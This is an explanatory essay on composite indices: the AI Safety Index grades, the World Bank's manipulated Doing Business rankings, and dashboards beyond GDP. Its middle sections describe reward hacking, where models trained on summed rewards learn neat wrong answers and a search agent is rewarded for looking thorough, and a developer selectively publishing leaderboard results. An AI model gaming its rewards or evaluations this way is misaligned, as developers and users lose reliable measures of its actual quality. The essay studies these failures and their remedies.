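The Future of Life Institute published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert gave every company one letter grade in each of those domains and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weights.

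| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 |
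| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 |

Nobody outside the institute can calculate how far the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Its summary of their comments shows that they sometimes disagreed. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some experts found little to evaluate, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Small disagreements could decide close results. If four experts graded a domain and one of them raised a company from D to D+, the company's overall score would rise by 0.0125, which is more than Z.ai's lead over Alibaba. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the experts.

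The institute publishes overall scores to two decimals but domain scores only as letters. On the American scale it uses, a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is graded C+ (2.3) rather than the much closer B− (2.7), and xAI's 0.65 is graded F rather than D− (0.7). An F in one domain may therefore stand for any score from 0 to just under 0.7.

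The next table shows the index scores recalculated. The middle columns use the letters' values. The last column doubles the weight of existential safety, using the published overall scores and the full range of scores each letter could stand for.

| Company | Published | Average of letters | Geometric mean, F = 0 | Geometric mean, scale raised by 1 | Minimum | Existential safety doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
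| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.48 | 1.3 | 2.47–2.52 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 1.3 | 2.14–2.20 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.90 | 1.0 | 1.87–1.91 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 1.13–1.23 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.75–0.85 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.56–0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.40–0.50 |
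| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.28–0.38 |

The geometric mean gives six companies a zero because each has an F in existential safety. Meta, with a C− for its safety framework, ties with Mistral, which has five Fs. The tie comes from the decision to count an F as exactly 0. If every F counted as the same positive number below 0.7, the six companies would rank in the order of their average letter grades.

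Counting an F as 1 and leaving the other grades alone would be worse, because an F would then score higher than a D−, and Mistral would overtake DeepSeek by having one more F. To keep the grades in order, a builder has to raise all of them by 1. The table shows scores calculated this way, with the 1 subtracted at the end. The order is then the same as for the average of the letter grades.

Raising the scale also weakens the geometric mean's penalty for low grades. Suppose one company has a C in all six domains and another has three As and three Fs. Both average 2.0. With F at 0, the second company's geometric mean is 0, but on the raised scale its score is 62% of the first company's. The value assigned to an F therefore determines how much good grades in other domains can make up for a failure.

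The minimum equals the existential safety grade because that is every company's lowest or joint lowest grade. Anthropic and OpenAI tie on letter grades, but Anthropic's underlying score must be higher, since the institute reports that Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment.

Doubling the weight of any one domain, including existential safety, could change only the order of Z.ai and Alibaba in the ranking, whatever exact scores the letter grades represent. Doubling the weight of governance would very probably put Alibaba ahead, because it has a D− there and Z.ai has an F.

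The dominance test explains much of this stability. In 18 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine companies, one company has a strictly better letter grade in all six domains, so no weights could reverse the order. These 18 are all the pairs that compare Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind with one of the other six companies. Some weights would reverse seven other pairs, and the letter grades are too coarse to show whether any weights could reverse the remaining 11.

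Anthropic's lead over OpenAI can be reversed, but only by a large change in the weights. Anthropic leads by 0.38 overall. Both companies have a C+ on risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there is under 0.4, and the largest ε is therefore at least 49%. If the other five domains kept equal weights, risk assessment would need at least about 57% of the total weight for OpenAI to come first.

Meta's lead of 0.44 over Z.ai is weaker. Z.ai has a C− for current harms and Meta a D−, a gap of 0.7 to 1.3 points, so the largest ε that keeps Meta ahead is between 25% and 39%. Z.ai would overtake Meta once current harms counted for between 38% and 49% of the total. Someone who cares mainly about harm that has already happened might well choose weights like that.

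### Why a stable order can still be wrong

These tests cover only the alternatives that the builder or a critic has thought of and has the data to try. For example, nobody can test how far the AI Safety Index depends on its choice of 37 indicators, because the experts did not grade the indicators individually.

The order of the nine companies is stable largely because they rank similarly across domains. One explanation is that a company that takes safety seriously does so in every domain. Another is that an expert's general opinion of a company affects all the grades that expert gives it. A third is that the grades partly measure openness. The institute relies mainly on public information and acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company that discloses little from one that does little. The five companies that answered its survey are the top five in the ranking. Answering is one of the indicators,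 but one indicator among ten in a single domain can't explain such large gaps.

Careful companies may also be more willing to answer questions, so this doesn't show that the ranking is wrong. But no formula can separate these explanations, because every formula uses the same grades. Separating them would take other evidence, such as confidential inspections or a record of which companies later had serious accidents. The institute says, for instance, that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. A company with poor protection could keep its place under every formula in the table.

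## How are the components of a score gamed?

Robustness checks take the component scores as given. But countries and companies usually know the formula behind their score and can adjust to it, and a training algorithm optimizes its formula directly. The formula therefore influences the component scores as well as combining them.

### Where the effort goes

Suppose someone has a fixed amount of effort to divide among the components of a weighted sum. Write eᵢ for the effort spent on component i and Iᵢ(eᵢ) for the resulting score:

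total = w₁I₁(e₁) + w₂I₂(e₂) + … + wₙIₙ(eₙ)

One more unit of effort on component i then raises the total by

return on component i = wᵢ × rise in Iᵢ per unit of effort

The return on effort for each component is its weight times how easily it can be improved. Someone who wants the highest total will move effort to the components with the highest returns until the returns are equal, and will put no effort into a component whose return is too low from the start.

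For example, a developer might have ten weeks to raise the average of two equally weighted safety tests. The first week spent on refusals adds 4 points to that test, and each further week adds half a point less than the week before. Each week spent on jailbreak resistance adds 1 point to the other test. To raise the average most, the developer should spend six weeks on refusals, gaining 16.5 points, and four on jailbreak resistance, gaining 4. Doubling the weight on jailbreak resistance would shift only about two weeks of work to it from refusals. Privacy, which neither test measures, gets no time.

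Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 in their multitask model of employment. A worker divides attention between several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. A bigger bonus for the measured tasks draws attention away from the others. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the best contract may be a fixed wage with no bonus, even when the employer can measure some tasks perfectly. The standard example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which discourages them from teaching what the tests don't measure.

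A fixed wage works only if people do some of the unmeasured work anyway, out of interest or conscience, and a training algorithm has neither. Some components are also easier to improve than others, but the reason is different for a training algorithm than for people. The algorithm can reinforce only what already appears among the model's answers. For example, a correct layout may appear in half of them, but a correct solution to a hard problem in only one out of fifty.

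The incentive can lead people to make a real improvement that takes little effort, as with the work on refusals. It can also lead them to raise a component's score without improving what it is supposed to measure, for example by training a model on the test's answers. Or they may neglect whatever the formula leaves out. These three responses need different remedies, and all three occurred in the World Bank's experience with one index.

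### Reforms aimed at an index

The World Bank's Doing Business index scored about 190 countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. According to *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an external review for the Bank, the Bank rescaled 41 components to a scale of 0 to 100, averaged them within ten topics and then averaged the topics, with equal weights at both stages. Many countries had similar totals, so a small change in score could move a country several places in the ranking.

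Some governments set targets for their rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a study by the Bank's own evaluators, reports that in 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Indonesia aimed for 40th, and India and Morocco for the top 50. Bank staff wrote memos for governments listing changes to laws and procedures that would raise their scores. The evaluators reviewed ten of these memos and found that the recommendations rarely drew on sources other than Doing Business, so they could miss a country's main problems.

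Many of the resulting reforms were real. Kuwait let people register companies online, and Mozambique cut the time it took to get an electricity connection. Morocco set up a committee to pursue reforms that the index measured, and the committee later took on problems outside the index. Easy improvements can therefore be useful in themselves and lead to others.

Other scores improved more than conditions did. The index relied on experts, mostly lawyers and accountants, who judged what would happen to an imaginary company that followed every rule. In one country, the government thoroughly streamlined construction permits, and its score could rise without anyone lying, even though businesses told the evaluators that approval still required meeting an official who expected a bribe. Alfaro and colleagues also heard of governments that told the experts how to answer. This would have been easiest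 where there were few experts, and in 14% of cases a country had only one or two on a topic.

The index also largely ignored roads, ports, public safety and workers' skills. Rwanda made more of the reforms the index counted than almost any other country, yet a 2019 assessment found that low skills and expensive energy were more pressing problems there. The formula at first rewarded the lowest tax rates, although governments need revenue to pay for the services businesses use. The Bank later stopped giving extra credit for total tax rates below 26.1% of profits. This removed the incentive to cut taxes further but did not reward better services.

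### Pressure on the people who produced it

The worst manipulation took place inside the Bank. In 2020 staff reported that colleagues had altered data in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank hired a law firm, whose report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), reconstructed what had happened from documents and interviews.

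In 2017 the World Bank was trying to raise more capital from its member countries, including China. A draft of its Doing Business 2018 report put China 85th, down from 78th, because similarly ranked countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected this for political reasons. Staff also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries' scores too.

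A small group then looked for data points that they could plausibly change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and taxes. China's total rose by nearly one point out of 100, enough to return it to 78th. Each topic counted for a tenth of the total, so the scores for the three topics had to rise by nearly ten points combined.

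Staff had tried changing the method before they changed the data. Using the better of two cities might be defensible if a builder chose it in advance. But a builder who tries several defensible methods after seeing the ranks can often find one that gives the desired result.

Machen and colleagues concluded that Georgieva and aides to Kim had pressured the staff. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of wrongdoing. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role in a statement quoted in niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*.

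Two years later, staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Machen and colleagues thought this was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia, which was paying the Bank for advice, including on matters the index measured. One change concerned a tax that the United Arab Emirates also had, so staff had to raise that country's score too. But Azerbaijan's score fell because Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index and by then a senior manager, ordered staff not to count three reforms they had checked. Djankov told the investigators that he distrusted the Azerbaijani government and still thought the decision was right.

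The Taipei Times (2020) and Azernews' *World Bank* reported the corrections that the Bank made in December 2020:

| Country | Edition | As published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Most improved country | No longer the most improved |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34th, outside the ten most improved | 28th, among the ten most improved |

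The World Bank's internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the Doing Business team for *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done so. They did not report it at the time because they feared retaliation.

### The end of the index and its successor

Alfaro and colleagues recommended that Doing Business keep its data but drop the total score and the ranking. They argued that the weights were arbitrary and that ranking countries invited interference. The World Bank (2021) went further and ended the report on 16 September 2021.

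Its successor, Business Ready or B-READY, gets some of its information from companies. The World Bank's *General Methodology* explains that experts still answer questions about regulations and public services, but surveys of businesses measure how well these work in practice. In the construction permit example, a simpler procedure would still raise the score for regulation, but companies could report how long approval really took. Influencing a large sample of companies is also harder than influencing two lawyers. The World Bank also publishes a manual of procedures and safeguards for producing the report, to protect the data from interference.

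B-READY reports scores for each area and avoids the word "rank", as the director responsible for it told Reuters in an interview quoted by ThePrint. Governments still rank themselves, and the Philippines counted itself 53rd of 101 economies in the 2025 edition. *Philippines climbs, reforms power business confidence*, from Context.ph, reports that the Philippine government now aims for the top 20%. Anyone can sort a list of scores, so avoiding the word does little to remove the incentive to game them, and the surveys seem the more useful change.

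### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

A training algorithm can produce the same imbalance without anyone faking anything. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on mathematics problems. They summed three equally weighted rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and acceptable length.

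Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which came from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2. The model had begun to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Under equal weights, the 0.696 it gained on format and length outweighed the 0.168 it lost on accuracy.

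A wrong answer that is short and well formatted earns 2 points, while a correct answer that is too long and badly formatted earns 1. Once nearly all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce, so accuracy is hard to recover. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because each reward measures something worth having and the problem comes from how they are combined.

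Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights as training proceeds. It keeps a running average of each reward and multiplies three factors:

- Shortfall is ln(1 + e^(5 × (average of all rewards − average of this reward))), which is large for a reward that lags behind the others.
- Volatility is 1 + standard deviation / average, which is large for a reward whose scores still vary a lot relative to its average.
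- Progress is ln(1 + e^(−5 × recent improvement)), which is large for a reward that has stalled or fallen.

The product is the reward's priority, and its weight is

weight = number of rewards × its priority / sum of all priorities

If format and length each averaged 0.94 at step 40, the shortfall factor would be 2.90 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others. Used alone, that factor would give accuracy a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. A short, neat wrong answer would then earn 0.4 instead of 2, and a long, untidy correct one would earn 2.6 instead of 1.

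The next table gives the Qwen model's results averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Weights during training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, with accuracy counting twice as much as each other reward | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
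| More weight on whatever has improved most recently | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights raised the average by 29 points but made the model much worse at mathematics. AMRP gave the best accuracy but the lowest average of the four trained models, so someone judging by the average would reject it. Preferring AMRP means deciding that accuracy matters more than format and length, which is reasonable for mathematics.

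That decision isn't built into AMRP's formula, however, which raises the weight of whichever reward lags. Here that happened to be accuracy. If the format had been very hard to learn and the problems easy, the formula would have raised format's weight instead. Yuan and colleagues also let the developer set a preference by multiplying each priority by a fixed number. Doubling accuracy's multiplier relative to the others gave an accuracy of 60.2, no better than AMRP without the multipliers.

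Equal weights don't always do this much damage. The accuracy of a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math 7B, rose from 8.5 to 15.9 with equal weights and to 18.6 with AMRP. The training method also matters. When Yuan and colleagues trained the Qwen model with GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, accuracy was 52.5 with equal weights and 57.2 with AMRP.

AMRP gained much less where the rewards were highly correlated, because there was little imbalance for new weights to correct. In open-ended conversation, with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, it raised the average from 78.9 to 79.5 for the Qwen model and from 81.0 to 81.6 for a Llama model. The test is also weak evidence that the answers improved, because the same scoring model supplied the training rewards and graded the results. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

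### An agent rewarded for looking thorough

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a similar failure in an AI agent that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Verma trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a linear reward with five components. Two components rewarded correctness, measured by word overlap with the known answer (F1), and "grounding", measured by comparing the answer with the retrieved text. The other three penalized using too many searches, repeating searches and formatting them wrongly.

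At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of questions left out of its training. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding measure to about 88%, but the agent got only 19.9% of the answers right. Training collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that a length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the formula was at fault because it rewarded good search behaviour even when the answer was wrong.

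The repair multiplies everything except correctness by a factor that depends on correctness:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It works like NVIDIA's gate on answer length, except that it rises gradually with F1, so a partly correct answer earns some credit for grounding.

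Verma reports that the gate stopped the exploitation and that a comparison run without it declined. But the formula also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so it doesn't discourage waste on questions the agent can't answer. An agent that answers wrongly gets 0 whether it makes one search or twenty pointless ones.

The account is better evidence of the failure than of how well the repair works. Two evaluations of the best version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not yet know why they differ. Verma also planned to remove the other components one at a time to see which mattered, but none of those runs had finished.

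### Submitting many models and publishing the best

An AI developer can also raise a published score by choosing which result to publish, without changing the formula, the test or the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard let developers test privately and choose which results to make public.

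A developer who tests many variants of a model and publishes only the highest score gains an advantage over one who submits a single model, because random error inflates the highest score. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, because the largest of 27 random errors is typically about two standard deviations above zero.

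Variants usually do differ, so selecting among them is also a legitimate way to find better models, though "better" here means better at winning votes. The version of Llama 4 that reached second place was one Meta had tuned for conversation, not the one it released for download. Scoring the chosen variant again with new votes easily removes the luck, but it doesn't help if voters prefer a style that has little to do with the quality of the answers.

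### What each remedy stops

The usual remedies are concave rules, shifting weights, hidden components and audits. Under a concave rule, such as the geometric mean, each further gain on a component adds less to the score than the one before.

| Remedy | Cheap gains crowding out harder ones | Faked components | Pressure on the producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave rule | Reduces it | Makes faking a weak component pay more | No effect |
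| Shifting weights | Reduces it | No protection | Gives producers another way to favour someone |
| Hidden components | Little effect | Stops rehearsed answers | Creates secrets that others want |
| Audits | No effect | Deters faking that auditors can detect | Helps if the auditors are independent |

The geometric mean directs effort towards weak components, because it rises more when a low score improves than when a high one improves by the same amount. In the mathematics example, if format and length had equal scores, the geometric mean of the average scores for accuracy, format and length would have fallen from 0.45 at step 35 to 0.43 at step 40, while the sum rose by 37%. The fall is small because large gains on format and length still make up for much of the lost accuracy. Applying the geometric mean to each answer separately would be much stricter, since every wrong answer would score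 zero, but a model that rarely succeeds would then have little to learn from.

A concave rule such as the geometric mean gives extra credit for raising low scores, so it also increases the gain from faking them. With components of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10, falsely raising the last to 0.15 adds 0.017 to the arithmetic mean and 0.065 to the geometric mean, almost four times as much. A builder who adopts a concave rule therefore has more reason to check the lowest scores.

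Shifting weights have a similar weakness. AMRP raises the weight of a lagging reward whether it lags because the skill is hard or because the measurement is bad. If a faulty judge gives low scores to everything except flattery, AMRP will push the model harder towards flattery.

In a published index, changing weights also make scores harder to compare over time and give the producers more discretion. Djankov brought forward a change to how Doing Business scored the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. In response to the internal audit, the Bank's management called the new method technically sound but acknowledged that it had come late and without enough consultation. AMRP's developers avoided this kind of discretion by fixing the formula before training. An index with changing weights would also need a rule set in advance.

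Hiding the weights of an index achieves less than one might expect. Someone who wants the highest average total and doesn't know the weights will simply use the weights they expect:

expected total = expected w₁ × I₁ + … + expected wₙ × Iₙ

Secrecy doesn't reduce the incentive to pursue easy gains unless it changes developers' expectations. Hiding the test questions is more useful, because developers can't train on answers to questions they haven't seen. But whoever keeps the questions secret becomes a target for pressure. The operator also has to limit repeated submissions, because they reveal which variants do well on the hidden questions.

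A component of the training reward can't stay hidden, because the algorithm responds to any effect it has on the total. But a developer can keep a separate test out of the reward and use it only for checking, which is how Verma found the agent's decline. The test loses some of its value if the developer keeps changing the reward until the test score looks good.

Audits are the most direct remedy for faking. Suppose a faked component brings a benefit b if nobody notices and costs a penalty c if an auditor catches it, which happens with probability p. Faking pays on average when

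(1 − p) × b > p × c

If auditors catch one fake in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the benefit of faking to deter it. For an AI company, the penalty might be losing its place in the ranking for a year. In training, the equivalent is a large deduction from the reward whenever a more careful check finds that an answer only looked good. This works only if the checks are frequent enough to affect what the model learns.

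An audit must also check whether the data are accurate. Doing Business had three layers of internal review, and the share of entries that skipped them before the draft went out for comment fell from 37% in the 2018 edition to almost zero in the 2020 edition. Yet five of the nine irregularities that staff later reported had passed all three layers. The reviewers worked for the managers who wanted the changes, so their approval showed only that the team had followed its procedure. Alfaro and colleagues recommended publishing the experts' anonymised answers, banning paid advice on how to raise scores, and setting up an outside board to reproduce the results before publication. These measures would have made the changes to China's data much harder to hide.

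None of the four remedies gives anyone a reason to work on a quality that no hidden or published component covers. A builder can add components, as B-READY did with its surveys, but some qualities are hard to measure. For those, Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests weakening the incentive, which for an index means basing fewer decisions on it. The Bank did the opposite with Doing Business, using its indicators in an estimated 676 projects worth $15.5 billion.

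For a training reward, a weaker incentive means training for fewer steps or limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. If Verma had stopped at step 500, the agent would still have answered 26.8% of the held-out questions correctly. But the reward was still rising then, so only the held-out questions could have shown that it was time to stop.

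## When is a dashboard better than a single number?

After the Doing Business scandal, Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to keep publishing its data but drop the total. That would have left a dashboard, a display that reports components side by side. Some dashboards also include a headline total, and economists disagree about whether they should.

### What a total makes possible

GDP shows how much attention a single number can attract. *Counting What Counts* (2026), written by economists and statisticians on the UN Secretary-General's High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, gives several reasons why governments still rely on GDP despite its known faults. One is the appeal of a single, simple, familiar number. GDP is also a weighted sum of unlike things. Statisticians multiply haircuts and lorries by their prices and add the results, so anyone who rejects all such sums would have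 to reject GDP too.

The group acknowledges that a dashboard doesn't show whether things have improved overall when some indicators improve and others get worse. Mixed results like these are normal with many indicators. If each of 31 indicators independently had a 90% chance of improving over some period, all 31 would improve only about 4% of the time.

A reader who concludes from a dashboard's mixed results that a country has made progress has implicitly weighted the indicators. Nobody else can see those weights, and the reader may not be able to state them. Ravallion could work out that the HDI's formula implied a value of 51 cents for a year of life in Zimbabwe because UNDP had published the formula. He couldn't have worked out the weights behind a minister's overall impression of thirty figures.

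### What a total conceals

Ravallion nevertheless distrusted most composites. In 2010 he used the term "mashup index" for a composite whose builder can choose components and weights with little guidance from theory or practice. GDP is not a mashup, because its weights are mostly prices people pay, and economists have a theory of what those prices reveal. A safety score has no such source of weights. When its builder gives honesty and privacy equal weight, the result looks like a technical summary, but the builder has settled a disagreement about values that readers may not know exists.

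In a 2009 report for the French president, Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi wrote that a meter combining a car's speed and remaining fuel in one value would not help the driver. A driver going too fast with a full tank should slow down, and one going slowly with a nearly empty tank should find petrol, but the meter might show the same reading for both. They used the example to argue for measuring sustainability separately from present well-being. They didn't reject composites altogether, and they asked statistical offices to provide the data people would need to build different ones.

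The car example also shows that people don't always combine the figures into a total in their heads. A driver deciding whether to stop for petrol looks at the fuel gauge and ignores the speed. A health minister choosing between vaccination programmes needs health figures, not an overall score for the country. People need a total only when they have to rank whole profiles or choose between them.

El Kotob (2025), a contributor to UNDP's Global Knowledge Index, offers a modest defence of indices in *Pointing the way*, published on UNDP's website. El Kotob compares an index to someone in Abu Dhabi who points a traveller towards Dubai. The direction is useful even if it is slightly off, but the traveller still has to find the right exits. El Kotob also warns against treating indices as definitive rankings. This is a good defence of an index that prompts readers to look further, but not of a score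 that triggers something automatically, because a training algorithm follows the number exactly without investigating further.

### Thirty-one indicators and no agreed headline

The latest international attempt to look beyond GDP has so far produced a dashboard. In 2024, governments asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The High-Level Expert Group, whose 14 members included Stiglitz, published its proposal on 7 May 2026.

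| Part of the dashboard | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Healthy life expectancy, loneliness, satisfaction with public services |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, multidimensional poverty |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

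Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already have the data. The group recommended developing a few headline figures later, but its members could not agree on any. It described two candidates, both starting from household income per head.

The first candidate adjusts income for inequality. The group left the formula open, but a simple version could use the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it:

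adjusted income = income × (1 − Gini) / (1 − reference Gini)

With a reference Gini of 0.40, a country with an income of $20,000 would get about $23,300 if its Gini were 0.30 and about $16,700 if it were 0.50.

The second candidate then reduces the result for every other dimension, such as health or air quality, on which the country falls short of a benchmark. Nora Lustig, who co-chairs the group, has set out an index of this kind with three other economists. The index is measured in money, so each deduction is a price that readers can question. The group wants those prices to reflect what people themselves would give up. It says researchers have estimated this for life expectancy but not yet for some other dimensions.

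Giovannini, Benczur and colleagues describe a similar measure, equivalent income, which accounts for life expectancy and for inequality in lifespans and incomes. Suppose someone earns $30,000, has a life expectancy of 70, and would give up $6,000 a year to live to a reference age of 80. Their equivalent income is $24,000. Poor people can give up little money, so a year of life would still have a low dollar value in poor countries. But that value would come from people's own choices, whereas Zimbabwe's 51 cents came largely from where UNDP had set a goalpost.

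The Club of Rome's *Moving beyond GDP is no longer a rhetorical ambition* recommended that the group create an overall index even though its methods would be contested. It also criticised simple weighted averages for masking weaknesses, so it was recommending a better composite than most existing ones. The United Nations (2026) reports that some governments still want no headline number, while others want a few or a single composite. Talks resumed on 10 November 2026 and are heading towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

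### Counting failures against cut-offs

One of the 31 indicators, the multidimensional poverty index, is itself a composite. UNDP and researchers at Oxford launched a global version in 2010, using a method by the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster. The method counts what people lack instead of averaging what they have, and uses two kinds of cut-off.

The first is a separate cut-off for each indicator. In the global index, for example, a household is deprived in schooling if no member who is old enough has completed six years of school. The ten indicators have weights that add up to 1, and a person's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which their household falls short.

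The second cut-off, k, applies to that score. People count as poor if their score is at least k, which the global index sets at one third. The index then averages the scores over the whole population, with every score below k set to zero:

M = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Here cᵢ is person i's deprivation score if it is at least k, and 0 otherwise. The result equals the share of people who are poor times the average deprivation score of the poor.

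A safety rater could apply the method to a group of models. In this invented example, the test of refusing to help with weapons has a weight of 0.4, and the other tests have weights of 0.2 each. The column headings give the cut-offs.

| Model | Weapons refusal (95) | Jailbreak resistance (80) | Honesty (80) | Privacy (80) | Weighted average | Failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 85 | 90 | 88 | 91.4 | 0 |
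| B | 99 | 96 | 98 | 60 | 90.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 85 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 92.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 96 | 75 | 78 | 70 | 83.0 | 0.6 |

Model C has the highest weighted average, although it helps with 15% of the weapons requests. With k at 0.3, C and D fail overall. They are half of the models, and their average failure score is 0.5, so M is 0.25. If D's developer fixed its privacy problem, half of the models would still fail, but M would drop to 0.20. A reader can also trace M back to the tests, since C's failure on weapons accounts for 0.10 of the 0.25.

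The method uses only passes and failures, so it works with letter grades. A fifth model could not change the order of the first four. C gains nothing from scoring 99 on privacy instead of 80, so a high privacy score cannot make up for its failure on weapons.

The second cut-off, k, excludes B's privacy failure from M. One reason to ignore a household's single deprivation is that it may reflect a choice or a survey error. A safety rater has less reason to overlook a failure and could set k at 0.2 or lower, which would raise M to 0.30.

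Counting failures also doesn't measure how bad each one is. C would get the same failure score if it refused 10% of weapons requests instead of 85%. Alkire and Foster offer a version that replaces each failure with its shortfall, (cut-off − score) / cut-off. C's shortfall on weapons is 0.11 and D's on privacy is 0.13. But this version needs scores on a meaningful scale, so letter grades no longer work.

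The method also uses weights. In the global index, the death of a child has a weight of one sixth, while poor housing, dirty cooking fuel and a lack of basic possessions each have a weight of one eighteenth. Ravallion objected that this makes the child's death equal to the other three together. He preferred to publish separate measures of poverty.

### Training needs one number

Standard training algorithms cannot use a dashboard, because methods such as GRPO compare answers by their total rewards. Some other methods need only a choice of the better answer in each pair, not scores. But choosing between a more helpful answer and a more careful one involves the same trade-off as combining helpfulness and care into a single score.

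Researchers have tried to postpone the choice. They calculate separately how the model's internal numbers would have to change to raise each reward, then look for one change that raises them all. While such a change exists, the developer doesn't have to sacrifice any reward. Once the model reaches the Pareto front, no such change is left, and the developer must either accept the point where the process happened to stop or decide which reward to sacrifice.

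Developers can use limits on violations or gated rewards to keep some components from being traded off against others. The algorithm still receives one number for each answer, but the developer has set a limit or a condition for those components instead of a weight.

Engineers can still have a dashboard. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy collapsed while the total score kept rising. A separate chart for accuracy would have shown this.

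### A release decision needs conditions

A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have to rank it against anything, so it can do without a total. It can test each danger separately and release the model only if this holds for every danger i:

capability i is below threshold i, or the safeguards against danger i are adequate

Many developers' safety frameworks work roughly like dashboards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, has separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "high" threshold in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and weakness at hacking doesn't exempt it from safeguards against biological weapons.

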